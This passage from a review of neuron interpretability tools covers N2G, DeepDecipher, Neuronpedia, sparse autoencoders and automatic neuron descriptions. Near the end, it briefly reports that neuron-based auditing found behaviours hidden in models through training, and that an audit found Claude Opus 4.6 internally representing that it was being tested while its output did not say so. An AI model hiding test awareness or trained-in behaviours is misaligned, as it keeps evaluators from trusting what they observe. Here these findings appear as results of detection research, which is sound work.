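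Even if "hola" is a single token, searching for one greeting reveals little about Spanish as a whole. The graph with Dutch and Swedish phrases comes from the same model, so the model's training data clearly included some text in other languages. Searching for a range of common Spanish words would be a better test.

The emotion counts may mostly reflect how common the words are and how many uses they have. "Love" occurs in "I'd love to" and "love song" as well as in statements about feelings, while "morose" is rare. The results for "the" and "dream" show how much counts can vary for reasons unrelated to emotion. Counting neurons for a word does not measure whether a model understands the emotion, although Garde and colleagues say the counts support benchmarks of emotional intelligence in language models.

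The "apple" case is stronger because the researchers looked at the context in each graph. But the search ignores capitalization, so it combines "Apple" and "apple", which are different tokens to the model. A neuron that responds only to "Apple" could appear to represent the company without using any context. To show that the model distinguishes the meanings, the researchers would need neurons that respond to the same token in one context but not the other.

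These counts also depend on the graphs, which are built only from top-activating texts and predict many firings that do not occur. A neuron that responds moderately to "happy" may not appear in the results, and with counts as low as 3 or 5, a few errors could change the order of the words.

Garde and colleagues acknowledge that DeepDecipher introduces no new method for explaining neurons, that it inherits the weaknesses of the methods it uses, and that its usability was "broadly untested due to time constraints". They nevertheless suggest that it could help engineers meet the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act, then still in preparation. None of the case studies tests this. Explaining why a system rejected a loan application, for instance, would require knowing which neurons affected the decision, but DeepDecipher's data shows only what activates each neuron.

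### The tools since 2023

The code for both tools was still public in May 2026, when Apart Research featured it at the top of its page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. DeepDecipher had 9 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and N2G had 23. Two years earlier, Garde's GitHub profile, albertsgarde, showed 8 for DeepDecipher. Stars are a rough measure of use, but these numbers suggest that few people outside the project used the code. The local set-up in the README downloads its texts from Neuroscope, so it works only while Neuroscope is online.

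Neuroscope is also not kept up to date with newer models, according to Gerstner and Schütze (2026) in *GLUScope*. Their survey of neuron tools covers Neuroscope and four others, but not DeepDecipher.

Many newer models also use a different kind of neuron, one with a gated activation function. It calculates two numbers from its input, passes one through a curve, and multiplies the result by the other. Either number can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. When both numbers were negative, the strongest activations often came just before the word "again". This combination made up only 17% of cases, and the researchers say they could not have found the pattern with a tool like Neuroscope. N2G would probably also miss it if it started from the same kind of examples. DeepDecipher's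 25 models all use the older, ungated design.

The most prominent tool of this kind is now Neuronpedia, which began with much of the same data as DeepDecipher. Its founder, Lin (2025), writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it started in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, combining OpenAI's data with Neuroscope's. It was initially a game in which people wrote descriptions of neurons. Players submitted over 10,000 descriptions, and half scored higher than GPT-4's.

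In early 2024, Lin dropped the game and rebuilt the site for researchers. It then focused on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's activations with a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. *Announcing Neuronpedia* reported pages for more than 600,000 latents and a way to test them on new text. DeepDecipher's pages, by contrast, displayed data its developers had collected in advance.

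Neuronpedia says it hosts "the world's first interpretability API" and dates it to March 2024. DeepDecipher's paper had described such an API five months earlier, with instructions and measured speeds of at least 56 requests per second. Lin makes a narrower claim, "the world's first interpretability and steering API". That may be correct, because DeepDecipher did not offer steering, which means changing a model's activations to alter its output.

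By November 2026, Neuronpedia covered recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and offered search over 50 million latents and other vectors. It had also returned to neurons, its original subject, with data on 8.6 million of them in nine models and 1.3 million community explanations. Anyone with a browser can search the descriptions by meaning or enter a text and see what it activates. The search by meaning weakens one of the main arguments for N2G. In 2023, Foote and colleagues preferred graphs partly because searching descriptions this way was complex.

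## Later use and revision of the method, 2024 to 2026

Neuronpedia's move from neurons to sparse autoencoders was part of a wider shift, and researchers soon applied N2G to autoencoders too. An autoencoder's latent, like a neuron, outputs one number for each token, so N2G can build a graph for it in the same way. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used N2G as a low-compute score for comparing autoencoders in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their largest autoencoder represented GPT-4's activations with 16 million latents, but they reported N2G scores for smaller ones trained on GPT-2 Small.

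### The "stop" problem

Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2023 method for scoring explanations with GPT-4 could reward descriptions that were far too broad. One unit activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every "stop" still got a high score, because the score depended much more on recall than on precision. The problem gets worse as autoencoders grow, since their latents become rarer and more specific.

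Measuring precision requires checking many texts in which the description predicts a firing. This was extremely expensive when GPT-4 made the predictions, but a neuron graph needs only a lookup. N2G should also handle the "stop" case well. Masking "don't" would switch the latent off, so N2G would keep that word as context and predict no firing for "stop" alone. The graph might still miss "never stop" if the examples did not include that phrase.

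### OpenAI's version of N2G

Gao and colleagues kept N2G's pruning and wildcards mostly unchanged, but they also inserted a padding token at the start of the shortened text to check whether the latent depends on a token's absolute position. Without this check, the graph for a latent that activates on a word only at the start of a text would predict activation wherever that word appears.

Their description doesn't mention a step in which BERT suggests other words. If they skipped that step, each graph contains only contexts from its own examples.

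The choice of examples changed more:

| | Foote and colleagues, May 2023 | Gao and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | The 20 texts with the highest activations | A random sample of activations above zero |
| Length of each text | 1,024 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Examples used to build the graph | 10 | Up to 16 |
| Examples used to measure recall | 10 | Up to 16 others |
| What counts as firing | More than half the maximum | Anything above zero |

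Random sampling makes the test harder and more informative because it includes the weak and moderate activations that the 2023 test left out. A recall of 0.6 is therefore a stronger result on the new test than on the old one.

### What the scores showed

Gao and colleagues used N2G to compare two kinds of autoencoder. The standard kind converts a vector x from the language model into latents z, and then back into an approximation x̂:

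z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The W's are tables of learned weights and the b's are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and a penalty during training pushes the other latents towards zero. The team's preferred kind, TopK, keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

N2G's recall was more than 1.5 times as high with TopK autoencoders as with ReLU autoencoders of the same size and with similar numbers of active latents, and its precision was more than 90% as high. As a hypothetical example, if recall rose from 0.40 to 0.60 and precision fell from 0.60 to 0.54, F1 would rise from 0.48 to 0.57.

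Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. That is plausible, because TopK removes most of the weak activations that a ReLU autoencoder keeps, and a random sample would include many of those. The comparison is less informative about N2G itself, because the TopK latents were easier for it to model.

Scores for individual latents varied widely. One graph, whose sample texts contain many words such as "pranks", "Prankster" and "Puns", had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another, whose sample texts contain digits in dates, times and codes, such as "04Jul65" and "06h30", had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Exact matching suits a latent that responds to a few recurring word pieces, but a graph built from 16 examples can cover very few of the possible strings of digits.

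Some high scores mean little because the latents fire so often. In one autoencoder with 2,048 latents, 512 were active on any given token, so the average latent fired on a quarter of all tokens. If a latent fires on nine tokens in ten, a graph that always predicts that it will fire has a precision of 0.9 and perfect recall without explaining what activates the latent.

A second test avoids this problem by using the size of each activation as well as whether there is one. Gao and colleagues replaced the latents with N2G's predictions, converted these back into a vector, put the vector into layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and measured how well the model then predicted text. They first rescaled each latent's predictions by a constant:

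c = E[sa] / E[s²]

Here s is the predicted activation, a is the real one, and E is the average over a set of tokens. If a graph predicts 1 on four tokens, but the latent outputs 1 on only one of them and 0 on the rest, c is 1/4. A graph with many false positives therefore has little influence on the result.

Using these predictions, the team could explain more of GPT-2 Small than with bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) alone. Bigrams are a weak baseline for a language model, but this test is more demanding than any in the 2023 papers, which did not check whether a graph could replace the neuron inside the model.

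N2G worked best on autoencoders with many latents and few active at once. Two of the team's other measures improved when more latents were active, up to a point. One measured whether single latents matched known properties of a text, such as its sentiment, and the other whether each latent affected only a few of the model's possible next tokens. Choosing an autoencoder by its N2G score alone could therefore mean choosing one that was worse in other ways. Gao and colleagues said that N2G was "only able to capture very simple patterns" and hoped for more expressive methods that still took little enough computation to test for precision.

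### Grouping examples by what the neuron detects

Meanwhile, Foote, the first author of N2G, returned to polysemantic neurons. An N2G graph can separate a neuron's behaviours into disconnected parts, but only based on their exact tokens. Foote's neuron embeddings instead group examples by the information the neuron responds to.

An embedding is an intermediate step of the neuron's own calculation, the list of entry-by-entry products of its input r and its weights w before it adds them up:

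e = r ⊙ w

A neuron with weights (1, 2, 1, 2) has the same activation for the inputs (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), because both give a weighted sum of 4. But their embeddings, (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0), have no nonzero entries in common, which shows that different parts of the input produced the activation in each case.

Foote measured the distance between two embeddings as one minus their cosine similarity, so embeddings that point the same way have a distance of 0 and those at right angles have a distance of 1. A standard clustering algorithm then merged the closest examples into groups, up to a distance of 0.5.

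Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 Small and kept up to 100 examples per neuron that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. Foote took the first 100 above this threshold rather than the strongest 100 to capture more varied behaviour. When the input vectors were multiplied by the weights before clustering, the median distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them. Without this multiplication, the distances were 0.31 and 0.63.

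The weights clearly make the clusters tighter and further apart. That doesn't prove the clusters are correct, because an algorithm that stops merging at 0.5 tends to produce small distances within clusters and large ones between them. Foote's evidence that the weights also reduced errors was anecdotal.

The individual cases are encouraging. The examples for one neuron in layer 7 formed six clusters, each grouping different wordings of the same idea. The two clusters about numbers of events were close together in the hierarchy. For the neuron whose main behaviour outnumbers a rare one by almost 50 to 1, a limit of 100 examples leaves about two of the rare kind. A reader could easily miss those two in a long list, but they stand out as a separate cluster.

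Neuron embeddings complement N2G more than they replace it. They can show that two differently worded texts activate a neuron for the same reason, but unlike N2G, they don't produce a rule for predicting activations from text. Foote's web interface still uses N2G's token importance to show which words in an example mattered to the neuron's activation.

Foote also tried to train better autoencoders by using the embeddings to penalise latents that respond to dissimilar inputs. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the penalty made the latents more uniform, and the median of the average distance between a latent's examples fell from 0.21 to 0.08. But the autoencoder also copied the network less faithfully, so replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 without the penalty.

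### The return to neurons

Autoencoders became popular because researchers believed that single neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be useful units of analysis. Several studies in 2026 challenged that belief. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for one task. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has".

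They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that preference, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average activations. The score, called faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference that survives:

faithfulness = (preference with the chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

Faithfulness is 0.95 if the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, the chosen neurons alone favour it by 3.8, and a model with every neuron fixed at its average shows no preference. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing only the chosen neurons at their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

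About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests, and the same number of autoencoder latents did no better. Arora and colleagues attribute the poor reputation of neurons partly to how they were measured. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, after it mixes the neurons' contributions, and circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap.

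In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called each a pole. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

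The essay also suggests that many neurons seem polysemantic because they start with one pattern and extend it to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". An N2G graph would probably show the abbreviation and the full phrase as disconnected parts, and a reader could mistake them for unrelated behaviours. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that it often activated when the next word was "boat". The tool had analysed only the preceding text, as N2G does.

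Reactions to the essay were divided. Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2023 study that found OpenAI's neuron descriptions unreliable, said it amounted to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. Explaining a single prediction may therefore involve a very long list of neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

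Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the output and reached a view closer to Cammarata's. They found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

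Together, these studies give good reason to think that neurons are worth describing, which is the assumption N2G was built on. They don't test whether token graphs describe neurons well. If anything, the "do it yourself" neuron suggests that a neuron can be coherent in a way that exact tokens fail to capture.

### How researchers describe neurons now

Neuron explanations are now usually English descriptions written by a language model. In October 2024 the research lab Transluce published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) produced them for about 4.6 cents per neuron, using the method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. For each neuron, they gave a model 10 to 20 of the texts that most activated it and had the model write 25 candidate descriptions. They trained a second model to predict the neuron's activations from a description,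 and kept the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the real activations.

The candidate descriptions for one neuron show why it helps to generate so many. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments that included "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored highest, at 0.86. The best English description was therefore very close to what an N2G graph contains.

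On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert who spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. Later layers had been harder to describe for N2G in its six-layer model, but in this 32-layer model the scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again.

Choi and colleagues also described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. One neuron is strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. N2G would find only the positive activations.

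Choi and colleagues' scoring had the weakness that Gao and colleagues had identified, since it used the 20 top-activating texts and only five random ones. When people tried the descriptions, Choi and colleagues saw the need for a score based on precision. They found "bible" neurons, for example, that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They also suggested that more formal explanations, precise enough for other programs to use, could supplement English, much as Foote and colleagues had argued for graphs.

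Shone and Dunlap also point out that the neuron adding "John" in two unrelated prompts has a Transluce-style automatic description that doesn't mention John.

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues went further and had AI agents run experiments on a neuron before describing it. They then tested the descriptions in three ways on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

- A model that read only the description could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.
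- When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that could be repaired. This covered strong activations only.
- Using the description, a model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the weakest evidence of the three, because "stop" would also distinguish "don't stop" from random text. The substitution test, which resembles OpenAI's second use of N2G, is more convincing because an incorrect description would noticeably worsen the model's predictions.

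Researchers have also begun to use neuron descriptions in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on their top-activating texts, their automatic descriptions and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in models through further training.

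Another approach describes a model's whole internal state on a token instead of individual neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn a vector of activations into text and another to reconstruct the vector from that text. A closer reconstruction requires the text to carry more information about the vector. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods.
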